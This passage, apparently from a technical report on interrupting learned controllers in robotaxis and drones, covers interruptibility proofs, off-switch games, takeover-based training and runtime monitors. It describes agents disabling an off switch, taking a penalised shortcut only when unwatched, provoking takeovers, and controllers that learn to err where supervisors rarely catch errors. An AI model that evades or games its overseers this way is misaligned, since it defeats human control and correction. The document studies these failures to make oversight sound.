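Theorem 2 covers joint action learners, which observe every agent's action and store a value for each combination of actions. An interruption changes which combination occurs, but not the reward or next state that a given combination produces. These agents therefore meet both conditions if they explore enough and use a neutral learning rule, in which the update and the recorded data depend on θ only through the state and the actions. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not.

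The difficulty is the size of the table. If each car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, ten cars have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of actions in every state. For 3,000 cars, the number of combinations has more than 1,400 digits.

### A matching game

Large systems therefore tend to use independent learners, which store values only for their own actions. Theorem 3 shows that such learners can fail the condition on learning steps even with Q-learning. The proof uses a single-state game, which can be pictured as two cars meeting on a narrow lane. Each car keeps left or right, and both earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise.

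Suppose that car A's operator always imposes left and car B's operator always imposes right. Car B's table also currently favours right. Car A goes left and earns a reward only if B goes left too, which requires three things:

1. B's operator does not interrupt, which has probability 1 − θ.
2. B explores instead of taking its preferred action, which has probability ε.
3. B's random choice happens to be left, which has probability 1/2.

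Multiplying these gives (ε/2)(1 − θ). With ε = 0.1, car A earns a reward for going left 5% of the time if nobody interrupts car B, 2.5% if θ is 0.5, and 0.5% if θ is 0.9. The changes to car A's table therefore depend on how often somebody interrupts car B. A joint action learner would avoid this, because it would store separate values for "left, left" and "left, right".

In Theorem 4, El Mhamdi and colleagues fix the problem by giving every agent a signal at each step that shows whether anyone has interrupted any agent. The agents then discard every step with an interruption. In the lane game, car A earns a reward for going left in ε/2 = 5% of the remaining steps, whatever the value of θ. They prove that independent learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration then satisfy both conditions.

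Discarding data can itself introduce bias, as Orseau and Armstrong had warned. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that if interruptions occur only when the agent reaches a particular state, deleting the interrupted steps makes that state seem unreachable. Their proof avoids the problem by assuming that the probability of each outcome, given the state and actions, is the same whether or not an interruption occurred.

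Remote operators often react to outcomes. If a cyclist appears once in every hundred times a car enters a junction, and an operator always stops the car within the same recorded step, deleting interrupted steps removes every cyclist from the data and makes the junction look safe. Recording shorter steps would help, because the cyclist's appearance and the stop would fall into separate steps.

### How much data survives in a large fleet

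If operators interrupt each car independently in a share θ of steps, the share of steps in which they interrupt none of m cars is (1 − θ)^m. El Mhamdi and colleagues use this formula in their proof, but the figures in the following example are not theirs. Suppose operators interrupt each car in 0.1% of steps. With one-second steps, that would be a one-minute stop about every 17 hours of driving.

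| Cars in one learning system | Share of steps that survive | Equivalent number of cars never interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 2 |
| 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 368 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 149 |
| 4,488 (Waymo's fleet in November 2026) | 1.1% | 50 |
| 20,000 (Waymo's reported target for 2027) | 0.0000002% | Almost none |

A fleet of 3,000 cars would therefore keep only about 5% of its steps and gain less usable experience than a fleet of 1,000. At this rate of interruption, each car added beyond about 1,000 reduces the fleet's total usable experience. The theorem holds for any number of cars, but the method becomes useless well before fleets reach the sizes companies are planning.

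This calculation is pessimistic in two ways. Interruptions often cluster, as when a power cut stops many cars at once, which leaves more steps without an interruption. Cars also mainly affect their neighbours, so a stop in Phoenix has little influence on what a car in San Francisco learns. If each car discarded only the steps in which someone interrupted one of the 50 cars in its group, about 95% of steps would remain. But groups change constantly as cars move, and Theorem 4 requires a signal covering the whole system, so a version for changing groups would need its own proof.

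### Which assumptions fail on real roads

The theorems rest on assumptions that are normal in this branch of mathematics. Most of them fail for a commercial fleet:

- **A finite number of states and actions.** Speeds and positions vary continuously. Engineers can divide them into steps, but practical controllers use neural networks instead of tables, and El Mhamdi and colleagues left those to future work.
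- **Full observation.** The agents must know the complete state at every moment. Real cars have blocked views, as in the collision that followed when a Waymo taxi lost sight of a police officer.
- **A way back from every state.** Agents must be able to reach any state from any other in finite time. A wrecked car cannot go back to the moment before the crash.
- **Endless exploration.** Every action must occur in every state without limit, and for a car that includes steering into oncoming traffic.
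- **Learning during operation.** The theorems concern agents that go on learning while people interrupt them. Robotaxi companies seem to improve their software mostly between releases, which makes both the danger and the proofs less directly relevant.
- **A truthful interruption signal.** One company could share such a signal among its own cars. It would not know when someone interrupted a competitor's car, and it might miss stops that a police officer ordered by hand.

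A simulator can satisfy most of these assumptions, because crashes there do no harm and the program can report every interruption accurately. Engineers could also avoid the bias by training the controller in a simulator without interruptions. But the controller would then have no experience of being stopped and released, which can cause other problems.

### EPFL's claim about safety in numbers

EPFL, the Swiss university where El Mhamdi and colleagues worked, publicised the result in much broader terms. *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* (EPFL, 2017) called it a major contribution to the development of autonomous vehicles and drones, "so that they will be able to operate safely in numbers". In it, Alexandre Maurer, one of the researchers, said the approach works regardless of the number of robots or the type of interruption. EcoCloud, an EPFL research centre,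 went further and suggested the result would make it easier to mass-produce autonomous cars and drones.

Maurer is right about the number of robots in that Theorem 4 holds for any finite number. His remark about the type of interruption is harder to defend, because the proof excludes interruptions that depend on the outcome of a step. The claim about operating safely does not follow, because the theorem covers what agents learn from interruptions, not whether a stop command arrives or whether a thousand stopped cars block an ambulance.

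Another member of the team, Rachid Guerraoui, told EPFL that AI "will always seek to avoid human intervention". This is too strong, since Q-learning does not do so under the conditions of the 2016 proof. El Mhamdi, more cautiously, said that for safety reasons the method could not be used without human supervision in the self-driving shuttle buses then running in the Swiss town of Sion. He suggested training the controller in simulation, then installing it in a car with little further exploration. This is a sensible use of the result, but much more limited than the claims in the publicity.

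### Giving a machine a reason to accept a stop

A safely interruptible agent is indifferent to the stop button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies when an agent would have a reason to keep the button working. In the game, a robot tries to serve a person but is unsure what the person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

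Suppose a delivery drone is about to lower a parcel into a garden. It estimates a 70% chance that the delivery is worth 10 to its supervisor and a 30% chance that it is worth −20, because children might be playing under a tree.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 if the supervisor can see the garden and always decides correctly.

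Waiting is better by 6 points because the supervisor's decision gives the drone information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, when the person is perfectly rational, a robot never loses by waiting, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If the drone's supervisor decides correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 13q − 6. This exceeds 1, the value of acting, once q is above about 54%, so even a mediocre supervisor is worth waiting for. But if the drone is 99% sure that the garden is clear, acting is worth 9.7, and waiting is better only if the supervisor is right more than 98% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. There too, the more certain the robot is, the more reliable the person must be for waiting to be better,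 and a completely certain robot should wait only for a person who never makes a mistake.

They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. The "suitably engaged" check in UN Regulation No. 185 rests on similar reasoning. But this reasoning can also justify a dangerous refusal to stop. If the drone's camera cannot see behind the tree and its software wrongly reports 99% confidence, the drone will calculate that it should ignore a supervisor who can see the children. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain and knows that the person is irrational.

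*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out another weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had raised themselves. A robot that can get the same information elsewhere may do better by disabling the switch, learning from those other sources and then deciding. Better sensors could therefore reduce a vehicle's reason to defer to its supervisor.

### Extensions of the off-switch game

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the game beyond a single decision. An agent repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, and learns from rewards when to defer. The original game is a special case with three states. Using rewards instead of uncertainty probably makes the idea easier to use with existing training methods, but deference is then only as reliable as the rewards.

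*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds many rounds and incomplete information to the game. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown. If either party chooses "off", the game must enter a permanent shutdown state, and the designer may add a penalty for shutting down late. This state resembles remote termination of a car's driving system, which lasts until a person lifts it. A drone has no such state available until it has landed.

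*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews a less reassuring theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The theorem concerns agents that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under its conditions, an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed reliably chooses to stop anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers shutdown presses it.

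This is consistent with the result for Q-learning, because Thornley's agents plan ahead and include the button in their plans, whereas Q-learning, under the right conditions, learns the values actions would have if no one interrupted. A controller that combined learned values with an explicit forecast of what its operator would do might behave more like Thornley's agents.

### Indifference does not make stopping safe

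MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley with which Armstrong was associated, summarised the aim of safe interruptibility as an agent that acts as though it will never be interrupted again. That can be the wrong aim for a vehicle, because a driver who expects that somebody might stop the car at any moment has good reason to keep off a railway crossing until the far side is clear.

Suppose a trip through a tunnel earns 10 points and a trip on an open road earns 9. Operators halt 5% of trips on either route, and a halted trip earns nothing. A halt in the tunnel also loses 100 points, because traffic behind may not stop in time. The tunnel is therefore worth an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points per trip, and the open road 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. Q-learning still chooses the tunnel, because it calculates the value of each route as if no trip will be halted. Ordinary Sarsa learns to take the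 safer open road because its estimates include the effects of halts, which is the bias that the theorems were designed to remove.

Engineers can have both properties if they deduct points from the reward whenever the car is somewhere dangerous to stop, whether or not anyone stops it. If they deducted 5 points for the tunnel, Q-learning would value the tunnel at 5 and choose the open road, and it would still learn nothing from the operator's habits. The engineers would have to know which places are dangerous, but that is easier than predicting when operators will intervene.

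Orseau and Armstrong identified a related gap in 2016. An agent that knows in advance when it will be interrupted should prepare for the interruption without resisting it, and they thought this might require a completely different solution. For example, a delivery drone that has to land for a scheduled airspace closure should not start a trip that it cannot finish before the closure.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a broader standard for AI agents in general. It says operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and whoever controls the environment should undo the effects of those actions where necessary. For a car stopped on a railway crossing, that would mean moving it off the tracks, which none of the theorems covers.

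The machine must also be safe when it resumes control. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, extend Orseau and Armstrong's scheme to a drone that sees only part of its surroundings, and add a rule for when a supervisor returns control. Their controller keeps a memory of earlier observations, which goes on changing while someone else flies the drone. They conclude that "safe interruption does not guarantee safe handback". In simulation, their best design reduced collisions after handback by about 74% compared with a standard controller.

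Conrad and colleagues also discard much less data than the repair in Theorem 4 would. During an interruption, they don't train the part of the controller that selects actions, since the supervisor chose what the drone did. They still use those steps to train the controller's memory and the part that predicts future reward. But if supervisors often intervene near a landing site, the predicted reward there may fall, and the controller could learn to stay away. The method therefore probably does not meet Orseau and Armstrong's definition, and Conrad and colleagues do not claim that it does. They studied one drone at a time, so the problem of Adam and Bob also remains.

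## Experiments with learned controllers that are interrupted

The theorems on safe interruptibility do not cover neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of numbers that training adjusts. To see how neural-network controllers respond to interruptions, researchers have to interrupt them during training and observe what they learn.

### The corridor with an off switch

Laurent Orseau, who co-wrote the 2016 proofs, helped design an early test of this kind at DeepMind for *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent moves one cell at a time across a grid that represents a small warehouse. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, and each run lasts at most 100 steps. The direct route goes through a narrow corridor, where one cell has a 50% chance of triggering an interruption that holds the agent in place until the run ends. The agent can disable the interruption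 by taking a detour to reach a button.

If the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12, half the runs on the direct route earn 50 − 8 = 42 points and the other half lose 100, for an average of −29. The detour always earns 38. An agent that tries only to maximize its points should therefore take the detour and press the button. The researchers also kept a safety score, hidden from the agent, that counted only runs without an interruption. The direct route does better on that score, 42 to 38.

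The researchers trained two algorithms from 20 random starting points each, for a million steps per run, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which learns from the results of its current behaviour, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts, after the researchers made sure the program recorded the action carried out during an interruption rather than the one Rainbow had selected.

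Another grid in the collection shows a drawback of this indifference. The agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, after which 90% of its actions are random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the route ahead as if none of its later actions would be random. When the researchers gave Rainbow the Sarsa update rule instead, it learned to avoid the flask.

The grids have at most 100 cells, and the designers placed the button in them on purpose. The test therefore cannot show how often a real controller would find an equivalent.

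### Using takeovers as lessons

Engineers who train driving controllers usually want an interruption to change how the controller behaves afterwards. If a person grabs the wheel because the car is drifting towards a parked lorry, the controller should learn not to drift. Several research groups have developed training methods that use such takeovers.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, put a person with a steering wheel in front of MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and other obstacles. Their method, HACO, gives the agent no reward for progress, so it learns only from the person and from its own driving. Each training step works roughly as follows:

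1. The agent selects an action, which combines steering and acceleration. If the person disagrees, they press a paddle and drive, and the simulator carries out their action instead. The program records both actions.
2. The program adjusts a value network so that the person's action gets a higher value than the action it replaced.
3. It also moves the value of the action that the car carried out towards the discounted value of what comes next, as in Q-learning but with no reward. The lesson from a takeover thereby spreads to the moments before it.
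4. At the first moment of a takeover, the agent incurs a cost that depends on how far its action differed from the person's. A separate network estimates how much of this cost will follow from any given action.
5. The program shifts the agent towards actions with a high value and a low expected takeover cost, with a bonus for variety so that it keeps exploring.

The cost in step 4 is

C = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (|a_n| |a_h|)

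where a_n is the agent's action and a_h the person's, each written as a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If the agent accelerates straight ahead, (0, 1), and the person brakes, (0, −1), the cost is 2. If the person also accelerates but steers slightly, (0.2, 1), the cost is only about 0.02. A takeover that changes almost nothing is therefore almost free.

Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, of which the person drove 8,316, and the car had about 30 collisions. The best conventional reinforcement learning method in the comparison needed a million steps to reach a similar success rate and had nearly 2,800 collisions. The HACO agent completed 83% of its trips unsupervised on 50 new road layouts.

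That figure measures only whether the agent arrived. The agent still averaged 0.79 collisions per test trip, compared with 0.16 for a human driver. The experiment is evidence of fast learning and safer training, but it doesn't show that the agent is fit to drive on the road.

### Agents that provoked takeovers

When the penalty for takeovers was removed, the agent learned to drive straight for the edge of the road, because the person always took over there and the person's actions had high values. Without a supervisor, it completed none of its test trips. The definition used in the gridworld test requires an agent to neither avoid nor seek interruptions, and this agent sought them.

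In another variant, Li and colleagues gave the agent a fixed penalty of 1 for every takeover, however much the person's action differed from the agent's. That agent learned to stay where it started. They attribute this to human reaction time. By the time a person takes over, the car may already be correcting its mistake, so the penalty falls on the correction. An agent whose supervisor intervened less often, but drove for longer each time, completed about 40% of its test trips. They ran each of these variants only once because human time was limited, so the exact figures could easily change if the experiments were repeated.

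Proxy value propagation, which the same researchers and others first presented in 2023, drops the takeover cost. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method sets the value of the person's action to +1 and that of the overruled action to −1, then spreads these values to earlier steps. The researchers had considered simply rewarding every step that a person drives, but in a preliminary experiment, an agent trained this way misbehaved constantly so that the person would stay in control.

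The labels avoid this problem because they give the overruled action itself a low value. They also don't teach the agent to avoid the place where the person took over. Suppose a person took over at a junction, and the discount per step is 0.99. Once the agent has learned to copy what the person did there, an action that leads to the junction has a high value, about 0.99.

### Later methods and real vehicles

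Peng and colleagues also reran HACO with a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, and it did much worse than in the original experiment. The table compares MetaDrive results from three papers. SAC is a conventional reinforcement learning method, behaviour cloning copies recorded human driving, and H-DSAC is a 2025 method that extends proxy value propagation.

| Method | Steps driven by a person | All training steps | Collisions in training | Test trips completed | Collisions per test trip |
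|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% | 0.73 |
| Behaviour cloning | 36,000 | 36,000 | None | 1% | 1.00 |
| HACO, steering wheel | 8,316 | 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| HACO, keyboard | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 14% | 1.65 |
| Proxy value propagation, keyboard | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| H-DSAC, steering wheel | 14,800 | 50,000 | 32 | 83% | 0.31 |

The gap between 83% and 14% for the same method suggests that these results depend heavily on the person and the controls. Supervisors also reported that agents whose driving varied randomly were tiring to correct.

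In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used H-DSAC to train an experimental vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, which is the most realistic test so far. A driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training ran for 100,000 steps at ten per second, or a little under three hours of driving. Takeovers were frequent at first and became rarer between 10,000 and 40,000 steps, then jumped at around 50,000 when the vehicle began to meet pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. By 80,000 steps it could complete the route without help. It then drove a second route it had not trained on, though the paper gives no success rate for either route.

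Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a wheeled delivery robot in a corridor within 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of human supervision. In an emergency-stop test, a person suddenly stepped in front of the robot and left after two seconds. The robot stopped and then moved on in all 20 trials, while a robot trained by behaviour cloning did so in 12. With only 20 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The robot was also responding to a person in its camera view rather than obeying a command.

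Other methods explicitly aim to reduce takeovers. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a person was driving 20% of the time after 20,000 steps, compared with 30% for HACO. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports better safety and more efficient use of the operator than earlier methods, in two simulators and under simulated disturbances, including cyberattacks. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) proposes a way for a car to copy a human driver during operation. For drones, the closest result is still Conrad and colleagues' work on handing back control in simulation.

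### Avoiding the error or avoiding the supervisor

These methods use interruptions to change the agent's behavior, while the proofs describe agents that interruptions do not change. The two aims are compatible if the agent learns only that a particular action was wrong. For example, a car that learns from several takeovers to brake earlier for cyclists should do so whether or not anyone is watching. Its operators can still stop it, but will need to do so less often.

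The aims conflict if the agent can reduce takeovers without correcting the error. This happens in the two-car example from El Mhamdi and colleagues, where Bob's car follows so closely that Adam dares not brake. That example is a thought experiment, but agents trained in one of the grids in *AI Safety Gridworlds* did something similar. The agent lost 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor was present, and none otherwise. A supervisor was present in half the runs, and the agent could see whether one was there. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

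Rainbow ignored interruptions in the corridor but adapted to the supervisor in this test, because the corridor's interruptions replaced the agent's action, whereas the supervisor changed its reward. A penalty for takeovers also changes what the agent optimises, so the theorems on Q-learning's immunity to interruptions do not cover such a penalty.

Suppose a controller gains 0.3 points in saved time by rolling through a stop sign and loses 1 point if a remote operator takes over. Operators catch the error 90% of the time on streets with good radio coverage and 10% of the time on streets with poor coverage, so the average penalty is 0.9 points on the first and 0.1 on the second. If the controller can tell the streets apart, it learns to stop where coverage is good and roll through where it is poor. Its takeover rate falls, but it still drives dangerously where operators rarely intervene.

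Proxy value propagation has no such penalty, but it treats the absence of a takeover as a sign that the person approves. Peng and colleagues therefore assume that the supervisor is attentive throughout training. This assumption is reasonable for one person watching one simulated car, but not for a remote assistant who looks at a car only when it sends a request for help.

A company could reduce the conflict by making the average penalty for an error the same everywhere. *AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests random inspections, which a fleet operator could adapt by having staff review recordings after the trip. If staff reviewed 5% of trips on every street and deducted 20 points for each error they found, the average penalty per error would be 1 point with or without radio coverage. Engineers would then not penalize live takeovers.

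### How companies train the controllers they release

Robotaxi companies seem to release fixed controllers and improve them through updates, but the IEA's account of this does not describe any company's training in detail. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), four of whom work for the Chinese automotive company Chongqing Chang'an Technology, write in *TakeAD* that controllers using a single network for the whole driving task typically learn by imitating large collections of human driving. They also report that test vehicles on real roads systematically record takeovers, but that no open collection of these records exists.

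Less is public about delivery drones. Common open-source autopilots mainly use hand-written control laws to keep an aircraft stable and on course, and these laws cannot learn from an interruption. But the camera systems used to find a clear landing place may rely on trained networks, which engineers could retrain on images from landings that a supervisor aborted.

TakeAD shows how takeover records can help train the next version of a fixed controller. The researchers had no real records, so they used a rule-based program in place of the human driver in a simulator. The program had access to the position of every vehicle, and took over for two seconds if it predicted a collision or if its steering differed too much from the network's. The researchers first trained the network to imitate a mix of the program's actions and ordinary driving, then to prefer the program's action to its own in each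 recorded takeover. Repeating the cycle with each new version raised the share of test routes that the car completed on time and without violations from 25% to 41%. The gains levelled off after the fourth round.

The network also tended to stay still after it had stopped, a known problem with imitation learning. The researchers added a rule that makes the car accelerate for one second if it has not moved for 2.5 seconds and sees no vehicle ahead. This cut the share of routes on which the car ran out of time from 29% to 14%, but its score for avoiding violations fell from 0.77 to 0.67. On a real street, the rule would also make a car move off after an officer had stopped it on an empty road. Anyone using such a rule would have to disable it whenever a person had ordered the stop.

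### How takeover records can bias the next version

Engineers who train a new version of a controller on takeover records risk treating every takeover as a correction. Suppose an operator stops a car because a passenger feels ill. If the training program labels the stop as better than driving on, the next version learns to hesitate at a place where the car did nothing wrong. This problem does not arise in TakeAD, because its simulated expert intervenes only in response to the car's driving.

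Training methods can amplify such mistakes. Proxy value propagation takes half of each training batch from steps that a person drove, so that these rare examples still influence training. If people drive 1% of all steps, each of those steps counts 99 times as much as one the controller drove. The extra weight is useful if the person was right but harmful if they took over late or misjudged the situation.

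Learned controllers can also pick up their supervisors' habits. When people took over HACO cars, they usually slowed them down, and the trained agents drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. Taxi passengers may welcome such caution, but a fleet that learned it from thousands of takeovers by nervous supervisors could obstruct traffic.

How a company chooses between versions may matter more than any of these. Suppose version A makes 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 km and supervisors catch 9 of them. Version B makes 12 over the same distance, but its errors are harder to notice and supervisors catch only 6. Version B has a third fewer takeovers but leaves 6 errors uncorrected instead of 1. A company that released the version with the fewest takeovers would choose B, and repeating this would favour controllers whose errors supervisors miss. This resembles the direct search that Langlois and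 Everitt analysed, with engineers doing the selecting. Counting collisions and near-misses as well as takeovers would reveal the problem, provided the count did not depend on the same supervisors.

### No direct measurement on the road

No one appears to have published measurements of whether a commercial robotaxi or delivery drone has learned to avoid interruption. Falling takeover rates are not enough to show this, because either avoidance or better driving would lower them.

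The driving experiments probably would not have detected a car avoiding interruption, even if their methods encouraged it. HACO and H-DSAC gave the car its route, so it could not choose a road where nobody would stop it. A person also watched throughout training, so the agent had no unsupervised driving to learn from. Commercial cars may be similarly limited if separate navigation software picks the route, but a learned controller could still adjust its speed, lane or distance from the car behind.

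A company could test whether a controller learns to avoid supervision by training two versions on the same data, except that only one version's data would include takeover records. Both would then run in a simulator and choose between pairs of routes or lanes that differ only in how easily an operator can intervene. In 400 choices, a controller with no preference would usually pick each option between 180 and 220 times. If the version trained on takeovers chose the poorly supervised option 260 times and the other version chose it 200 times, the takeover records would be the likely cause.

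## Engineering designs that place the stop outside the learned controller

Engineers usually let a learned controller propose actions and give a simpler, separately checked component, called a runtime monitor, the power to override it. This approach is called runtime assurance. Engineers seldom try to prove that the controller itself will comply with a stop command. If the monitor works, it prevents the controller from driving the car into a wall, even if the controller has learned unsafe behavior from its supervisors.

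### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which was already about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. It has four elements:

- A complex controller does the driving or flying. It may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify.
- A monitor watches the state of the machine, and often the proposed action too.
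- A switching rule determines when the monitor takes control away.
- A backup controller does something simple, such as braking in the lane, that engineers have verified beforehand.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the monitor does not become harder to verify as the complex controller grows, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the controller changes. This is attractive to a robotaxi company that releases new software every few weeks.

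The complex controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded and the instructor radioed three times, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

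### When the monitor has to act

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish the constraint set from the safe set. The constraint set contains the states in which the car has not broken a safety limit, and the safe set contains those from which it can still avoid breaking one. The monitor has to keep the car in the safe set.

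If the obstacle is stationary and the backup is to brake, the edge of the safe set is the stopping distance. At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², that is 30 metres, as calculated earlier. But a monitor that waits until the obstacle is 30 metres away will act too late, because it checks only at intervals and the controller can accelerate between checks. Before it lets the controller continue, it has to make sure that the car will still be able to stop at the next check:

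D ≥ v·T + ½c·T² + v′·t + v′²/(2a), with v′ = v + c·T

Here D is the distance to the obstacle, T the time between checks, c the maximum acceleration the controller can command, t the delay before the brakes take effect and a the rate of braking. The first two terms are the distance the car may travel before the next check. The last two are the stopping distance from v′, the higher speed it may have reached by then. With ten checks a second and acceleration of up to 3 m/s², the monitor has to act 32.6 metres from the obstacle.

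Without the extra 2.6 metres, the monitor can brake too late. Suppose it uses the 30-metre rule and the obstacle is 30.5 metres away at one check. The monitor lets the controller continue. A tenth of a second later, the car is 29 metres away, travelling at 15.3 m/s and needing 31 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 16 km/h.

Less frequent checks require much more room. A monitor that checked once a second would have to act at 58 metres. If the distance sensor could be wrong by a metre, the monitor would need another metre.

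The rule also assumes that engineers know how well the car brakes. On a wet road that allowed braking at only 3 m/s², a car at 15 m/s that began its stop at 32.6 metres would hit the obstacle at about 31 km/h, even though the monitor had worked as designed.

### What ASTM F3269 asks of a drone's monitor

The main standard for such monitors on drones is ASTM F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to drones of all sizes that contain a "complex function", meaning hardware or software that has not gone through the usual aviation checks. Examples include neural networks and cheap commercial autopilots.

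The standard divides the safety system into an input manager, which checks incoming data, a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Its main requirements are these:

- The designer defines the outer bounds of safe behaviour and a trigger threshold that leaves time to recover before the drone reaches them. If the drone crosses the outer bounds, the safety system has failed.
- The designer measures every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.
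- The recovery function may use only data that the input manager has passed.
- Exactly one source controls the output at any moment, and only the monitor selects it.
- The designer works out where the system provides protection and ensures that the drone uses it only there. Protection exists only where the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it.

The last requirement can greatly narrow the conditions in which the system is usable. If a monitor works day and night but the emergency landing relies on a camera that needs daylight, the system covers only daytime flights.

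ASTM also recommends, but does not require, an acceptable rate of false alarms and measures against chattering, in which control flips rapidly between the complex function and the recovery function. The standard sets no figures for false alarms, delay or reliability, so the designer derives them from a safety assessment of the whole aircraft. This makes sense for a standard that covers both toys and cargo drones, but it means that compliance with F3269 is little guide to how well a particular drone's monitor works.

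### NASA's flight tests

NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia flight-tested a monitoring system on an eight-rotor drone, treating the drone's commercial autopilot as untrustworthy (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024, *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*). The monitor ran on separate computers and chose among responses that the autopilot already offered.

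| Hazard | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation fails | Land immediately | 1 |
| Less than 200 seconds of battery left | Land immediately | 1 |
| Pilot's radio link lost | Fly to an assigned landing place | 2 |
| Obstacle within 50 feet | Hover | 3 |
| Risk of a crash onto people | Land immediately, fly to the landing place or carry on, depending on the estimated risk | Depends on the response |

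In the first 61 flights, from August 2021 to July 2022, the team disconnected the monitor from the autopilot and compared the monitor's logged decisions with what they expected. In the next 54, up to October 2023, the monitor commanded the autopilot directly. On one of these flights, it ordered a hover twice because of nearby buildings, sent the drone towards its landing place as the drone approached a crowd, and finally ordered an immediate landing. On another, it responded to six hazards, including a low battery. The autopilot responded almost at once and as expected in nearly all cases.

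The pilot could also overrule the monitor, using a dedicated radio channel to operate a relay that disconnected the monitor from the autopilot. After the monitor intervened, the pilot used the relay to fly the drone past the hazard. The relay guarded against a faulty monitor, but it also allowed a single switch to disable the monitor's protection.

The buildings and crowds were virtual, and the researchers never disabled a real motor. They simulated the danger of losing control by giving the system data that indicated a strong wind. Ancel and colleagues say this approach gave good verification results but not full validation.

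The monitor had no backup controller, which was a more serious limitation. It could signal the autopilot to land, but if the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft, nothing else could land it. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full design would need an independent controller for this case. The tests are therefore much stronger evidence that the monitor can detect and rank hazards than that it can stop an aircraft whose autopilot has failed.

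The immediate landing also shows how hard it is to choose a safe response. The monitor triggered the descent because the drone was over a dense crowd. A controlled landing is better than a crash, but flying on for a few seconds might have been safer for the people below.

### Overruling a learned pilot

Unlike NASA's autopilot, the one Boeing tested was a learned controller. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a neural network trained to steer around another aircraft and demonstrated on a Cessna Caravan in Washington State in 2021. In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. Most failures began with the aircraft already too close together. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the network should not fly without a safety layer on top.

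The network produces 20 waypoints covering the next 400 seconds instead of moving the rudder directly, so a monitor can inspect the whole plan before the aircraft follows any of it. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) outlines such a monitor, built by the aerospace company Collins. The monitor predicts the other aircraft's path and its own aircraft's path under two plans, one from the network and one from a conventional backup planner, then selects one of the plans. The trials included a deliberately defective network, but Cofer's slides give no success rates.

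The slides also report that a mathematical checking tool found cases in which the Boeing network would not turn the aircraft away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Random simulation can easily miss such cases, so there is good reason to have a monitor even after the network has passed thousands of tests.

### Filters on the road

Switching to a backup is abrupt, so many recent designs for cars use a safety filter, which changes the controller's action only as much as necessary. If the controller steers slightly too far left near a kerb, the filter reduces the steering angle without changing the speed.

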